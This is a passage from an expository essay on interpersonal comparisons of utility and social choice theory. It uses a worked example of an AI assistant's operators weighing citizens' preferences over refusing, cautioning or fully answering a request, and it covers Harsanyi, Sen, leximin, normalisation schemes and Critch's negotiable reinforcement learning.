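Harsanyi also proposed using what economists call *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation, with that person's tastes, and being another person in another situation, with theirs. For example, a citizen might ask whether she would rather be one of the 45, receiving full answers and disliking them, or one of the 35, receiving refusals and disliking those. If she would rather be the first, by her judgement the first is better off. Her preferences between lotteries over such lives would also let her compare the sizes of gains and losses.

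Extended preferences give everyone the same comparisons only if everyone has the same extended preferences. Harsanyi thought they would, given enough information. Differences in taste have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and the description of each life can include those causes. He argued that once the descriptions are complete, people have nothing left to disagree about.

The philosopher John Broome replied in a 1993 paper, *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference*. Suppose Alice grew up among climbers and Bob lost a brother to climbing. Both read complete descriptions of an adventurous life and a cautious one, including the upbringing that goes with each. Alice may still prefer the adventurous life and Bob the cautious one, because their own histories influence how they rank the two lives, and including histories in the descriptions doesn't remove that influence. Broome's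 objection seems decisive against Harsanyi's argument for agreement, though people might agree for other reasons.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2018), Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman found extended preferences less mysterious than earlier critics had, but they doubted that these preferences could rescue the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers. They argued that, depending on the details, the resulting account conflicts with that theory, yields too few comparisons, or has other odd commitments. For instance, if Alice's extended preferences determine how well off Bob is, the answer may depend on Alice's tastes, when under the theory only Bob's should matter. If a comparison counts only when everybody agrees on it, many comparisons will be missing.

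### Matching the top and bottom of each person's preferences

Another proposal, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman discussed in 1995, extends the first table's scale of 0 to 1 for everybody to all the outcomes a person has preferences about. List reports that Hausman thought utilities can be compared between people only if utility means preference satisfaction, and that in that case it is justified to treat the top of each person's scale as equal to the top of everyone else's, and likewise the bottom. He did not think this helped utilitarians, because he denied that preference satisfaction in this sense is what matters morally.

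This scale is less crude than one for three options, since a mild distaste for full answers would take up only a tiny part of it. However, two people whose preferences are completely satisfied are both at 1 by definition, even if one of them wanted little and feels little. A utilitarian who cares about suffering or joy can't use the scale to find out whether the two lives contain the same amount of it.

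### Comparisons that settle only some questions

Many comparisons don't require a precise scale. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato gives the example of Zara, who is healthy, comfortable and safe among her friends, and Juan, who is in a concentration camp with his friends. Zara is better off on almost any idea of well-being. If their circumstances were similar, it might be impossible to say which was happier. Pivato therefore represents well-being by an incomplete ranking, which orders only some pairs of lives.

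Sen had worked out a similar idea for utilitarian totals in 1970. An observer allows a range of weights on people's units of utility and ranks one option above another only if it has the higher total under all of them.

For the citizens, suppose the operators are confident only that nobody's units, as written in the first table, count for more than 1.3 times anyone else's. Refusal does worst against a caution when the units of the 45 count for 1 and everyone else's count for 1.3, and even then it leads by 45 to 44.1. A full answer also always beats a caution. In its least favourable case it leads by 28 to 27.3, once the points that the 35 and the 20 give to both options cancel out. Whether refusal beats a full answer depends on the weights.

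So the operators can rule out the caution without deciding between the other two options. Unanimity alone would have ruled out nothing, because the citizens disagree about every pair. The caution wins under the Borda count and in pairwise majority votes, so even a rough comparison of strength of preference can overturn the result of a vote.

Pivato thinks that rough comparisons of utility are enough for many policies, such as disaster relief, transfers from the very rich to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. They help least when gains and losses are similar in size, as they are when an AI assistant chooses between refusing a request and answering it in full. The assistant can't postpone this decision, as a government sometimes can, because it has to respond to the user.

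### Whether people use rating scales alike

Researchers ask people in surveys how happy or satisfied they are and average the answers, which is safe only if a 70 from one respondent means the same as a 70 from another. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this on American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their main sample had 3,358 people, whom they selected for careful answers from the 5,970 who finished the survey.

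Participants each rated 33 aspects of their own well-being on a slider from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions, which the researchers designed to have the same true answer for everyone. Nine of these were visual, such as how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was. The other nine described a situation, such as having a good or a poor memory, and asked participants to rate it as if it were their own. If two people rate the same circle differently, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale or from error.

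People who gave high numbers to the circles and lines also tended to give high numbers to their own lives. The correlation was weak, at 0.12, but it is hard to explain except by habits of rating. Ratings of the described situations correlated more strongly with people's ratings of their own lives, at 0.39, though participants may have read their own circumstances into the descriptions.

The researchers used two numbers to describe each person's rating habits. A *shift* moves all of someone's ratings up or down, and its standard deviation was 7.87 points. A *stretch* spreads the ratings out or squeezes them together around a value near 60. They estimated that 95 per cent of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, where 1 is the average. If two people with no shift both see their well-being rise from 60 to 80 on the average person's scale, the one with a stretch of 0.4 reports a rise from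 60 to 68, while the one with a stretch of 1.6 reports a rise from 60 to 92. Developers who average annotators' ratings of an assistant's responses would face the same problem if the annotators differ this much.

The method corrects statistics about groups far better than individual ratings. Correcting one person's rating means dividing by her estimated stretch, and even 18 questions give too noisy an estimate for that. For groups, the correction made little difference to how life satisfaction varies with income, marriage and similar factors, but it changed several results about anxiety. It also cut measured inequality of well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error in the answers, and only one fifth came from correcting for differences in scale use.

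Benjamin and colleagues also checked the correction against facts about height and weight. Participants rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and separately gave their height in feet and inches. The standardised relationship between rated and reported height rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after correction, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the paper in 2025. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, called the paper a major methodological innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The other reviewer, Alberto Prati, questioned whether the correction would work with only two or three calibration questions, which is all that most large surveys could include. At the time, the researchers were preparing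 a revision with data from a large representative sample.

Other problems with scales remain even when everyone has the same shift and stretch. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few points of the life-satisfaction scale, and that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does so. He argues that studies have therefore consistently underestimated the effect of income on reported well-being. The steps of a scale may also be unequal, so that a rise from 3 to 4 means more than a rise from 7 to 8. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers to see how much this matters. Mildly unequal steps rarely changed whether a factor appeared good or bad for well-being, but they made estimates of the effects' relative sizes unreliable. Policy-makers need those relative sizes to decide whether one group's gain is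 worth another's loss.

None of this answers Jevons's objection, because a person who felt everything a thousand times more strongly could still rate the circle like everybody else and call her own happiness a 70. Calibration questions reveal differences in reporting by having people rate the same circle, but no two people can have the same feeling to rate. Benjamin and colleagues say that a common scale for answers is necessary but not sufficient for welfare comparisons. The question must also capture the right kind of utility, and the corrected numbers must be the right measure of it.

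### Digital minds

Harsanyi's inference relies on people having similar bodies and reactions, so it is weakest for artificial minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered digital minds that could gain much more than any human from the same resources. Such minds might run faster than a brain and so have more experience in an hour, or they might feel more intense pleasure than any human can. They could also be copied in very large numbers. Shulman and Bostrom thought that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity.

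A language model's behaviour is poor evidence of what it feels. Having learned from human writing, it may describe distress in the same words as a person, whether or not it feels any. When a human stranger uses those words, the simplest explanation is a feeling like one's own, but imitation explains the model's words at least as well. An observer would need a theory of which physical processes produce feelings and how strong those feelings are, and there is no agreed theory that does this.

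### Acting while the dispute continues

A sceptic who runs the public assistant still has to choose a response, and every choice favours some citizens over others. Suppose she refuses to compare citizens' utilities and adopts the caution because it wins the majority votes. If the 45 and the 35 count equally, the caution has the highest weighted total of the utilities in the first table only if each of the 20 counts for more than 1.58 times as much as any other citizen. She never made that judgement and can defend the vote as a fair procedure, but the 45 and the 35 bear the same losses as if she had made it.

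Robbins accepted this more readily than many of his followers. He called his own approach to political questions provisional utilitarianism, which counts each person as one. He described the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod over comparing people's utilities as "very slender". He asked economists to admit that giving people equal weight was an assumption.

Someone who believes utilities can be compared must make the same admission, because even the best evidence yields a comparison only when combined with a rule such as Harsanyi's or a reference scale such as List's. She should also check how much her conclusion depends on that rule or scale. Refusal loses its lead over a full answer if the units of the 35 grow by 6 per cent, and the stretch that Benjamin and colleagues measured varies far more than that, fourfold across the middle 95 per cent of people.

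## What each kind of comparison makes possible

Amartya Sen found a way to study interpersonal comparisons without first deciding whether they are justified. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, he replaced Arrow's list of rankings with a list of utility functions, which give each person's utility for every option. He then limited how much of this information a rule may use by requiring it to rank the options the same way for any two lists that carry the same meaningful information. For example, if operators believe that people's units are incomparable, doubling the utilities of the 35 must not change the rule's ranking.

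Each view about comparisons thus corresponds to a set of changes to the utilities that must not affect the social ranking. The table lists six views from *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) and from Blackorby and Bossert. In the table, *u* is a utility, *f* is any increasing function, *a* is any number and *b* is any positive number. A subscript *i* means that the function or number may differ from person to person.

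| Information | Changes that must not matter | What a rule can compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | *u* becomes *f*ᵢ(*u*) | Nothing |
| Cardinal, no comparison | *u* becomes *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*u* | Nothing |
| Comparable levels | *u* becomes *f*(*u*) | Who is better off |
| Comparable differences | *u* becomes *a*ᵢ + *bu* | Who gains more |
| Full comparison | *u* becomes *a* + *bu* | Levels and differences |
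| Ratio scale with a natural zero | *u* becomes *bu* | Levels, differences and ratios |

The utilitarian total fails the tests in the first three rows and passes those in the last three.

Arrow's other conditions carry over. Independence now means that the social ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people get from those two. If a rule must also handle every profile, and must rank two options equally when they give everyone the same utilities, then it must ignore every feature of the options except those utilities. It cannot, for example, value honesty or freedom for their own sake. Blackorby and Bossert defend this restriction with the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that if one option is better for society than another, it should be better for at least one person.

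### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Lotteries can reveal cardinal utilities, but Sen proved that this information isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result. A citizen from the 45, for example, has utilities of 1 for a refusal and 0 for a full answer. Multiplying them by 0.01 and adding 0.5 gives 0.51 and 0.5, while multiplying them by 1,000 gives 1,000 and 0. Without comparisons between people, a rule has to treat all three pairs alike.

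The same is true of any two options *x* and *y*. If a person's utilities are *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*), they can become any other pair of numbers *v*(*x*) > *v*(*y*) by using

*b* = (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)) / (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) and *a* = *v*(*x*) − *b* · *u*(*x*).

The multiplier is positive because both gaps are positive. Independence allows the rule to use only these two numbers per person, and rescaling removes everything about them except their order. Arrow's theorem assumes the rule has only this information, so it applies here.

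Cardinal utilities carry more information than rankings only when there are at least three options to compare, as when a caution lies a fifth of the way from a full answer to a refusal. But relaxing independence to let a rule use the utilities of three options at a time doesn't help if there are four or more options. d'Aspremont and Gevers cite a result by Julian Blau that shows why. Suppose the options are R, C, F and the reworded full answer F′. If two profiles have the same utilities for R and F, we can construct a third that matches the first on R, F and C, and the second on R, F and F′. The social ranking of R and F must be the same under the third profile as under each of the other two, so it must be the same under those two. The social ranking of R and F therefore depends only on the utilities of R and F.

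### Ranking by the worst off

If levels are comparable, the operators can compare how the worst-off citizen fares under each option. Taking the first table's scales at face value, they should then choose the caution, because it is the only response that leaves nobody at 0.

*Leximin* uses the same idea to break ties. It orders the citizens from worst off to best off under each option, then compares two options at the first position where the utilities differ. Under R, the first 55 positions have a utility of 0. Under F, only the first 45 do, and the 46th has 0.4, so F beats R. The full leximin ranking is C, F, R.

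D'Aspremont and Gevers explain why comparing only levels leads to extreme rules. Suppose a change affects only two people, raising the worse-off person from 1 to 2 and lowering the other from 1,000 to 3. An increasing function can turn 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 into 1, 998, 999 and 1,000, so that the worse-off person gains 997 and the other loses 1. A rule that uses only levels must rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, so it must always favour the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favour the better-off one.

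They show that leximin is the only rule based on levels that meets independence and four other conditions:

- Strong Pareto: an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which person has which utilities.
- Separability: people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking.
- Minimal equity: the rule is not the reverse of leximin, which gives priority to the best off.

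Under leximin, a tiny gain for the worst-off citizen outweighs any losses to the other ninety-nine, provided they remain better off than she is. The operators can use other rules based on levels if they drop separability and accept a weaker Pareto condition. For instance, they could compare the options by the utility of the fiftieth citizen from the bottom, which is 0 for a refusal, 0.2 for a caution and 0.4 for a full answer, so they would choose the full answer, F.

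### Adding up gains and losses

If differences are comparable but levels are not, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity are enough to single out the utilitarian total. Suppose there are two people, and one option gives them utilities of 1 and 7 while another gives them 3 and 5. Subtracting 1 from both of the first person's utilities and 5 from both of the second's leaves all gains and losses unchanged, so the ranking must stay the same. The first option now gives 0 and 2, and the second gives 2 and 0. Anonymity makes these a tie, so the original options tie. With two people, the same steps work for any two options with equal totals, and if the totals differ, strong Pareto ranks the option with the larger total higher.

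On the first table's scales, the totals put refusal first, a full answer second and a caution last, the exact reverse of leximin's ranking.

Each rule uses information that the other doesn't use. Replacing every utility with its square root doesn't change who is better off than whom, but the totals become 55.8 for the caution, 47.6 for the full answer and 45 for the refusal, so the caution now has the highest total. Adding 1 to all the utilities of the 45 and the 20 doesn't change anyone's gains or losses, so the refusal still has the highest total. But the worst-off citizen now gets 0 from the refusal, 0.2 from the caution and 1 from the full answer, so leximin selects the full answer.

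Without anonymity, comparable differences also allow weighted totals, in which some people's utilities count for more than others'.

### How far the escape from Arrow goes

Being able to compare both levels and differences of utility still leaves few rules to choose from. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers for groups of at least three people. Given strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity, a rule must either be leximin or follow the utilitarian total whenever totals differ. These conditions therefore rule out moderate priority for the worse off.

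Roberts illustrates the problem with two people. Suppose a rule ranks utilities of 10 and 10 equal to 8 and 14. Under full comparison, changing the common unit and zero must not affect the ranking, so the rule must also rank 10 and 10 equal to 9 and 12, and to 6 and 18. It therefore can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also can't distinguish a society in which everyone is destitute from one in which everyone is rich, because adding the same constant to all utilities must not affect the ranking.

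A ratio scale with a natural zero allows moderate priority. The operators could add up the square roots of people's utilities, which gives more weight to gains for those who have little. A caution then wins with 55.8. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 4 doubles each sum, so the ranking stays the same. However, 0 must mean something definite, such as a life that is neither good nor bad, and in the first table it means only a citizen's least favourite response. If everyone's true utilities were 1 higher, the sums would be 118.6 for R, 118.2 for F and 115.9 for C, so R would win.

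Roberts's second criticism is that the utilitarian total relies on some of the information that independence was supposed to exclude. An observer may know only which gains and losses are larger. Suppose switching from one option to another benefits one person and harms two. If the gain is 5 and the losses are 4 and 3, the total falls. If the gain is 8 instead, the total rises, even though the order of the gain and losses is the same. Roberts proves that a rule that can use only this order for the two options in question must add up the utilities of exactly two people and ignore everyone else. To get actual sizes, the observer has to compare these gains and losses with others that involve further options.

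Values other than utility are also hard to include. Suppose the operators value openness for its own sake and add 3 points to the full answer, which then beats refusal by 46 to 45. If they double everyone's utilities but keep the bonus at 3, refusal wins by 90 to 89. A fixed bonus makes sense only if utility has a fixed unit, which none of the six rows provides. Roberts shows that under full comparison, a weighted total can include such values only by changing the weights on different people's utilities. With comparable differences alone, it can't include them at all.

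He suggests that observers who lack information could estimate the missing comparisons by assigning probabilities to different sets of utilities, then choose the option with the highest expected total. But the result can depend on whose units the operators hold fixed, and that choice is itself an interpersonal comparison. Suppose the units of the 35 are equally likely to count for half or twice as much as everyone else's. If the operators hold everyone else's units fixed, the 35 have an average weight of 1.25, and a full answer beats refusal by 51.75 to 45. If they hold the units of the 35 fixed, everyone else has an average weight of 1.25, and refusal wins by 56.25 to 45.

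### Harsanyi's theorem

Sen's framework says which rules are possible once people's utilities are comparable to some degree. A theorem by Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reaches a weighted total from assumptions about risk instead. Suppose that everyone agrees on the probabilities, that each person maximises expected utility, and that society also ranks lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would. Suppose too that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then the social utility of an option must be

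*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can't all be zero or negative.

An example with two people shows the idea behind the proof. Let option X give them utilities of 1 and 0, Y give them 0 and 1, and Z give both 0. Suppose society values X at 3, Y at 2 and Z at 0. A coin toss between X and Y gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and society values it at 2.5. If a fourth option gives each person 0.5 for certain, both are indifferent between it and the coin toss. Society must be indifferent too, so it values the fourth option at 2.5, which is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5.

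Two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities must be equally good for society, so social utility depends only on people's utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and society's in the same proportions. The only functions that preserve averages in this way are weighted sums plus a constant.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example, 3 and 2 are the values society placed on X and Y. For the hundred citizens, some positive weights make refusal the best choice, others a full answer and others a caution, and all of them satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

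*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) describes a version of the theorem that yields equal weights. It considers all possible profiles rather than just one and adds anonymity. But equal weights have a definite meaning only once someone has fixed each person's unit of utility, because doubling a person's utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight.

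### Whether the sum measures well-being

Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's theorem isn't really about utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the utilities in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries. A person's well-being might be a different function from their utility, even if both rank the options in the same order.

Suppose every citizen's well-being is the square root of their utility in the first table. The 45 are still indifferent between a caution and a gamble with a one-in-five chance of refusal and a four-in-five chance of a full answer. They are indifferent only because they like taking risks, since a caution gives them a well-being of 0.45 and the gamble gives them 0.2 on average. Total well-being is highest under a caution, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights, is highest under refusal.

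One reply is to assume there is no gap, as Blackorby and colleagues do when they adopt what Broome called the Bernoulli hypothesis, according to which the value of a prospect to a person is the expected value of her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Defenders of Harsanyi also ask what else could give meaning to amounts of well-being. Choices between lotteries supply a cardinal scale, and these defenders see no reason to believe in a second one. This argument is less persuasive to people who think they can judge, without considering any gamble, that one improvement in their lives was twice as large as another.

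Separating well-being from these utilities can also lead an operator to override a unanimous preference. In the example, each of the 45 would rather take a 21 per cent chance of refusal than be certain of a caution. If all hundred citizens had the same preferences as the 45, an operator who maximised expected total well-being would still give them the caution. Sen and Weymark may be right that Harsanyi's sum doesn't measure total well-being, but a utilitarian who measures it differently has to reject at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

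In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that society maximises expected utility. If two people have equal claims to one medicine, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply choosing one of them. But a society that maximises expected utility must be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing if it values the two possible outcomes equally. Harsanyi's supporters can reply that people may care about fair treatment, in which case receiving the medicine after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism.

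### When people disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if people differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, a society with a single set of probabilities and utilities can respect unanimous preferences only by adopting one person's preferences.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example of the conflict. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing it equally.

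A society that weights Alice and Bob equally must still prefer sharing. The bet yields a total of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing yields 40, so no probability of red can justify the bet. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because Alice and Bob favour the bet for incompatible reasons.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gave up the single set of probabilities and kept the requirement that the AI system's policy be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Each person judges the policy by her own beliefs before the system starts to act. If the system can choose between policies at random, then for any Pareto-optimal policy there are weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that it maximises

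*w*₁ × (Alice's expected utility by her beliefs) + *w*₂ × (Bob's expected utility by his).

Alice's expected utility is a sum over the possible colours, in which each term is her probability of that colour times her utility from what the robot does when it sees it. Bob's is the same with his probabilities. Grouping the terms by colour shows that when the robot sees colour *o*, it should maximise

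*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*U*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*U*₂,

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are Alice's and Bob's probabilities and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their utilities. The robot therefore multiplies each person's weight by the probability she or he gave to what it saw.

If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Alice then gets the whole cake, because that is best whenever her share of the weight is above two thirds. A robot with fixed weights would ignore the colour and either share every cake or always give the whole cake to the same person. Critch and Russell prove that at least one of Alice and Bob would then expect less than 27.

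Weights can also shift gradually. Suppose there is a new cake every day, and Alice thinks each one has a 60 per cent chance of being red, while Bob thinks the chance is 40 per cent. After one red cake the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot splits the cake between them. After two, the ratio is 0.36 to 0.16, which gives Alice 69 per cent of the weight, so she gets the whole second cake. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes whose interests the robot favours. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights would stay the same and Harsanyi's formula would apply.

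In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea on a small simulated grid. One person believed that the agent's moves always succeeded, and the other that they failed 20 per cent of the time. Each wanted the agent to reach a different goal. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second person's goal, then turned towards the first person's after eight successes in a row. When moves could fail, the agent's first move failed, and the first person's weight immediately fell to zero.

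The researchers also estimated the losing side's expected reward as the agent moved. In the first world, the second person's expected reward dropped sharply when the agent turned. Desai and colleagues warn that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, so an agreement that suited both sides at the start may not last.

The effect on the public assistant could be odd. Suppose the operators are about to run a safety trial of full answers, and the groups of 45, 35 and 20 give probabilities of 80, 40 and 60 per cent to a rise in climbing accidents. Suppose also that the result doesn't change anyone's utilities. If accidents rise, refusal has the highest weighted total at 36, against 22 for a caution and 18.8 for a full answer. If they don't, a full answer has the highest at 24.2, against 14 for a caution and 9 for refusal. The new weights would also apply to every later decision,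 so citizens who forecast accidents well would have more influence over unrelated matters, such as how the assistant discusses religion.

Critch's result also assumes that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper objected that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough, and that they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one. Another reviewer hoped that rewarding accurate predictions would remove the temptation to lie about beliefs.

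In the cake example, Alice gains by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and accepts her false claim that she thinks red and green equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which gives her 36 per cent of the weight, enough for half the cake. By her real beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from sharing the cake.

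## Rules that set a common scale or need none

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted total of people's utilities but doesn't determine the weights. An operator who has no factual basis for comparing citizens' utilities can still set a common scale by convention, or use a rule whose result stays the same when anyone's utilities are rescaled. Both approaches use only cardinal utilities, without comparisons between people. Sen showed that such utilities don't avoid Arrow's result, so the ranking of two options under these rules has to depend partly on something other than people's utilities for those two.

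### The same range for everyone

*Relative utilitarianism* stretches or shrinks each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. Person *i*'s normalised utility for option *x* is

(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are her lowest and highest utilities for any option on the list. Someone who is indifferent between all the options gets 0 for each. The first table already uses this scale, so the rule picks refusal.

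Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived the rule from axioms in 1999. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a simpler derivation that stays closer to Arrow. They split his independence condition in two. The first part requires that preferences about unavailable options not affect the ranking of the available ones, and the second that removing an available option not change the ranking of the rest.

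Peitler and Schlag weaken one part at a time. They call an option *comparable* to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. The lottery can differ from person to person. In the weakened conditions, only comparable options have to be irrelevant. Peitler and Schlag also require strong Pareto, anonymity and a society that maximises expected utility. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets all these conditions, provided there are at least 2*n* + 4 conceivable options for *n* people. A language model can easily meet this requirement for a hundred citizens, which is 204 options.

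Roughly, the argument starts from Harsanyi's weighted total. Adding or removing options inside everyone's range doesn't change the ranking, so a person's weight can depend only on the top and bottom of her scale. Once everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, anonymity makes the weights equal.

Dhillon and Mertens relied on a related axiom about redundant options. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) adapted it to people who disagree about facts. Brandl's rule averages their probabilities and adds up their normalised utilities. In the example of Alice and Bob's cake, it chooses sharing over the bet.

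### The same variance for everyone

Sen objected in 1970 that other scales look just as fair as 0 to 1, such as one that sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that some scales are more even-handed than others. Suppose one citizen likes three of four responses equally and hates the fourth, while another likes one and hates the other three equally. Their preferences are mirror images, but on Sen's alternative scale the gap between liked and hated responses is one third for the first citizen and 1 for the second.

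Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour *variance normalisation*, which replaces each utility with

(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ,

where sdᵢ is the standard deviation of person *i*'s utilities over the options. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the ranking, so only the division matters. The standard deviation is 0.432 for the 45 and the 35, and 0.411 for the 20, whose utilities therefore gain a little weight. Refusal still wins, narrowly, with 104.2 against 100.5 for a full answer and 85.7 for a caution.

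Their case rests on giving everyone "equal say", which they define in two ways. The first is geometric. A citizen's utilities for three options are the coordinates of a point, and the points with three equal coordinates form a line that represents indifference among all the options. The farther a citizen's point lies from this line, the more say she has. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of her utilities, which supports variance normalisation. But if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, it equals half the range of her utilities, and the same argument supports relative utilitarianism.

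The second way draws on the study of voting power. It measures how much a person can expect the decision to improve if she is given a tiny amount of extra weight, before anyone knows what the others want. Only variance normalisation makes this expected gain equal for everyone. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, a different scale makes that chance equal for everyone by equalising the average gap between two options.

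Cotton-Barratt and colleagues develop these arguments mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but the formulas are the same for citizens. They also object to scaling utilities by their range. Suppose one citizen sorts all responses into acceptable and unacceptable, while another thinks a few are wonderful, a few are terrible and the rest are about equally good. On the scale from 0 to 1, the first citizen has a full point at stake in many ordinary decisions and the second has almost nothing. Variance normalisation reduces this imbalance, because the first citizen's utilities have the larger standard deviation.

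### Which options count

Both scales depend on the list of options. Suppose the operators add a response D that dares the user to try the climb. It is worth −1 to the 45 and 0 to everyone else, so nobody prefers it to a refusal. Adding D doubles the range of the 45's utilities, and their normalised utilities become 1 for R, 0.6 for C, 0.5 for F and 0 for D.

| Scale | R | C | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
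| Range, without D | 45 | 36 | 43 | – |
| Range, with D | 45 | 54 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Variance, without D | 104.2 | 85.7 | 100.5 | – |
| Variance, with D | 63.2 | 78.5 | 104.4 | −63.2 |

Adding a response that nobody likes changes the winner from R to F on both scales. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed this weakness in the scale from 0 to 1 in 1951.

Variance normalisation is also sensitive to duplicates. If the operators add a second wording of the refusal that everyone values exactly as much as the first, a full answer wins by 104.4 to 98.8. Relative utilitarianism ignores such copies, since they don't change anyone's highest or lowest utility. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight each option by the prior probability of facing it, so two wordings could share the weight of one. The operators would then have to estimate those probabilities.

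Setting a new scale for every decision can also produce cycles like Condorcet's. When there are only two options, everyone who has a preference gets the same gap between the two options, so both methods reduce to majority voting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that all such scales can produce these cycles, and they prefer one scale that covers every decision a person might face.

Peitler and Schlag illustrate the advantage of a wider scale with an example from Pearce (2021). Five kindergarten children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two options, the first wins by four to one. If it also covers conceivable options in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each child's range, and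 the cure wins.

The wider scale needs a list of every conceivable option, and the result can depend heavily on what the list includes. If D is on it, D helps a full answer win even if the assistant could never produce D. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that people will often have little idea where an option lies among all possible options. They accept this because they want a standard of correctness rather than a usable procedure, but an assistant's operators need a procedure.

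### Mild and intense preferences

Critics object that these scales, like Hausman's matching of best and worst outcomes, give mild and intense preferences the same weight. A citizen with only a slight preference among the three responses gets full weight, which drops straight to zero if she becomes indifferent.

If full answers harmed the 45 ten times as much as they pleased the 35, neither scale would reflect the difference. How damaging this is depends on what the scale is for, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes. The scale may be a claim that people's true ranges or variances are equal, which the critics can deny. It may be a fairness device to limit the influence of people with extremely strong preferences, in which case ignoring intensity is the purpose. Or it may be a convention for reaching agreement when there is no fact about how people compare. The criticism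 does not defeat the second and third purposes, but operators who rely on them can't also claim to maximise total well-being.

### The Nash product

Multiplying utilities instead of adding them removes the need for a common unit. If one person's utilities become ten times larger, the product for every option also becomes ten times larger, and the ranking stays the same. But adding a constant to that person's utilities could change the ranking, so the rule has to fix a zero for each person. In his 1950 theory of bargaining, John Nash set the zero at the outcome two people get if they fail to agree. The *Nash product* multiplies everyone's gains over this fallback.

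It follows from strong Pareto, anonymity and two further axioms:

- Ratios: the ranking of two options depends only on the ratio between each person's gains from them.
- Continuity: small changes in gains don't make the ranking jump.

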